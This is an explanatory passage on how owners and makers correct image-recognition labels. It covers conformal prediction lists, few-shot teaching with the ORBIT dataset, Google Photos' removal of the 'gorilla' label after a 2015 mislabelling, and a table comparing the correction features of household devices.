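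That trust can lead to mistakes when the software is wrong. One of the 20 names was "bandage", which the model recognised poorly. People who saw the model's lists tended to do worse on such objects than people who had no help. On the other two tasks, both with text, people with conformal lists were less accurate than the model's top answer alone. The lists also didn't make people consistently faster. An owner can look at a photograph for much longer than 0.22 seconds, so lists might matter less in a kitchen, or owners might be better at rejecting bad ones.

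*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for people to use a list of possible labels is not well defined. A list of "tomato, pepper" doesn't show which is more likely or by how much, and someone allergic to one of them would want to know. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the order and the scores, but a product could display both.

With this design, the owner does a little work for each doubtful item. Each choice corrects only one entry, so the next small red pepper will bring up the same two names unless the software stores the answer. A "none of these" button would let the owner reject the listed names for the mango, but it would help only if the list had made the owner look at the picture.

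### Teaching the software one's own objects

An owner may want a name that no maker would put on a list, such as "my blue mug". Software called a teachable recogniser can learn a new object like this from a few examples. Samsung's older refrigerators had a basic version that let owners save up to 50 packaged products.

Massiceti and colleagues' *ORBIT* (2021) is a collection of videos for building and testing such software. Blind and low-vision people recorded the videos on their own phones in everyday settings. The objects include house keys, wallets, remote controls, white canes and Braille displays. Some videos show an object alone, and others show it among other items.

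The collection supports a few-shot task, in which software must recognise an object from only a few examples. A simple method is to convert the example pictures into features, average the features for each object, and give a new picture the name of the object whose average is nearest to the new picture's features.

Suppose two features measure how white a tub is and how red its lid is. The saved pictures of the yoghurt average 1.0 and 0.2, and those of the soya dessert average 0.8 and 0.9. A new tub measures 0.9 and 0.7. Its distance from the yoghurt is √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51, and its distance from the soya dessert is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, so the software labels it soya dessert. The owner can add a third product by supplying a few pictures, because the software can compute the new average without retraining the network.

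This method still has a closed label set, although the owner can extend it. A mango with values of 0.1 and 1.0 is 0.71 away from the soya dessert and 1.20 away from the yoghurt, so the software would call it soya dessert. If the maker adds a rule that rejects any match more than 0.5 away, the software will label the mango as unknown, and the owner can teach it the name.

A few examples don't always help much. In the ObjectNet experiments described earlier, retraining on eight pictures of each kind of object brought only a modest gain. That task was harder in one way, because the software had to recognise any of thousands of different mugs, for example, whereas an owner usually wants it to recognise one. But examples made at home can be poor, since someone who can't see the screen may film only part of an object. *ORBIT* was also meant to show how to help people film better.

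General models have since made some of this teaching unnecessary. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reused 1,069 of the *ORBIT* videos, from 51 people, to test models that describe what a video shows. These videos covered 92 of the object categories in *ORBIT*. A general model that has learned what keys look like can label a set of keys without the owner's teaching, but it can't identify whose keys they are, so people will still need to teach it personal labels.

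The owner teaches the system to recognise an object before any mistake occurs. The lesson lasts only as long as the object looks the same, so a redesigned package may require a new one. If the owner saves a soya dessert as yoghurt, the system will keep labelling it yoghurt.

### Removing a label altogether

In 2015, Jacky Alciné, a computer programmer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under "Gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that a senior Google engineer replied to his complaint within about two hours and asked to examine the data.

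Google's lasting remedy was to stop using the label "gorilla". An article in the AI Incident Database describes a test that Wired ran in 2018. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had blocked the word in searches and image tags after the incident, and that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) found the block still in place five years later. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) summarises the test, which used 44 pictures. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app couldn't find gorillas either.

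People who had photographed monkeys could no longer find those pictures by searching. They might also have thought the pictures were gone, because Google returned an empty result without saying it had blocked the word. Google could have avoided this confusion by telling users that the search was unavailable.

In the New York Times article in the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesman says the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This resembles the rule for robot vacuums, which weighs errors by their harm. If calling a person a gorilla were a million times as bad as failing to label a real gorilla, the app should show the label only when the chance that the picture shows a person is below about one in a million. Nobody could rely on a classifier's scores to be that accurate, so the only safe choice is never to show the label.

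The other designs would not have been enough. Calling a person an "animal" is as insulting as calling them a "gorilla", and so is offering a short list of possible labels that includes "gorilla". Google could have blocked the label only in pictures that contain people, but this would work only if the software detected every person. Two former employees told The New York Times that the original error arose because the training data had too few photographs of Black people. Software trained on such data might also fail to detect the person, and would then show the label anyway.

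Removing a label guarantees that the word won't appear, but the network may still misrecognise the people it mislabelled in other ways. The method of removal also affects what the app shows instead. If a picture of a gorilla scores 0.90 for "gorilla", 0.06 for "bear" and 0.04 for "dog", an app that hides the top label can show nothing. If the maker instead deletes "gorilla" before softmax, the remaining scores become 0.60 for "bear" and 0.40 for "dog", and the app may confidently call the gorilla a bear.

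Google has since rebuilt the search with its Gemini models, so the 2023 test doesn't show how the newer search handles primates. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google is adding a switch back to the classic version. A vision-language model has no single label to delete, so Google would have to filter the model's words or the user's searches, and a filter for "gorilla" and "monkey" would miss "great ape".

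### The designs beside the household products

The table sets these designs beside the features of the refrigerator, cameras and robot vacuums from earlier sections.

| Design or feature | Who does the work | How long it lasts | Help with the next unfamiliar object | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader name | Software, then volunteers on iNaturalist | Until someone adds a specific name | Yes, if it fits a known group | A wrong specific name scores too high |
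| Short list | User | For one entry | None | The right name isn't on it |
| Taught object | User, in advance | While the object looks the same | Only after another lesson | Poor or wrong examples |
| Removed label | Maker | Until the maker restores it | Prevents one wrong name | Users lose correct results |
| Samsung's renaming | Owner | For one entry; later effect unknown | Unknown | The owner doesn't notice the error |
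| Samsung's unknown item | Software, then owner | Until the owner names it | Yes, if the software abstains | Clear pictures of non-food get names |
| Google's feedback buttons | Owner, then Google | Unknown | Possibly, after retraining | The wrong description remains |
| Google's Pet Memory | Owner | Until the owner deletes the fact | None | A stray gets the pet's name |
| iRobot's obstacle photographs | Owner | For one area of floor | Little | The robot ignores a later hazard |

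All the household features depend on the owner to start or finish the correction. Samsung's renaming and Google's feedback buttons help only after the owner has noticed a problem, so they are a poor defence against plausible errors. Software can give a broader name or list an item as unknown before the owner notices a problem, but only if its confidence score is low when the label is wrong.

Samsung's renaming and Google's thumbs-down button are easy enough to use by Amershi and colleagues' guidelines, but neither company fully explains what a correction will change, as the guidelines also recommend. iRobot's photo review does better because it states how each answer will affect where the robot cleans.

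Makers don't appear to publish how often owners correct labels. The iNaturalist discussions suggest that many people accept whatever the software offers, even on a site meant for identifying things correctly, and that most corrections come from a small number of volunteers, whom a household doesn't have.

Knowing how long a correction lasts would help owners judge whether it is worth making. Suppose a family buys a tub of the same soya dessert every week and the refrigerator always labels it yoghurt. Renaming each tub takes ten seconds, or almost nine minutes a year. Saving the product once might take a minute. An owner who doesn't know that products can be saved, or whether renaming one tub changes how later ones are labelled, will probably leave the wrong name on the list.
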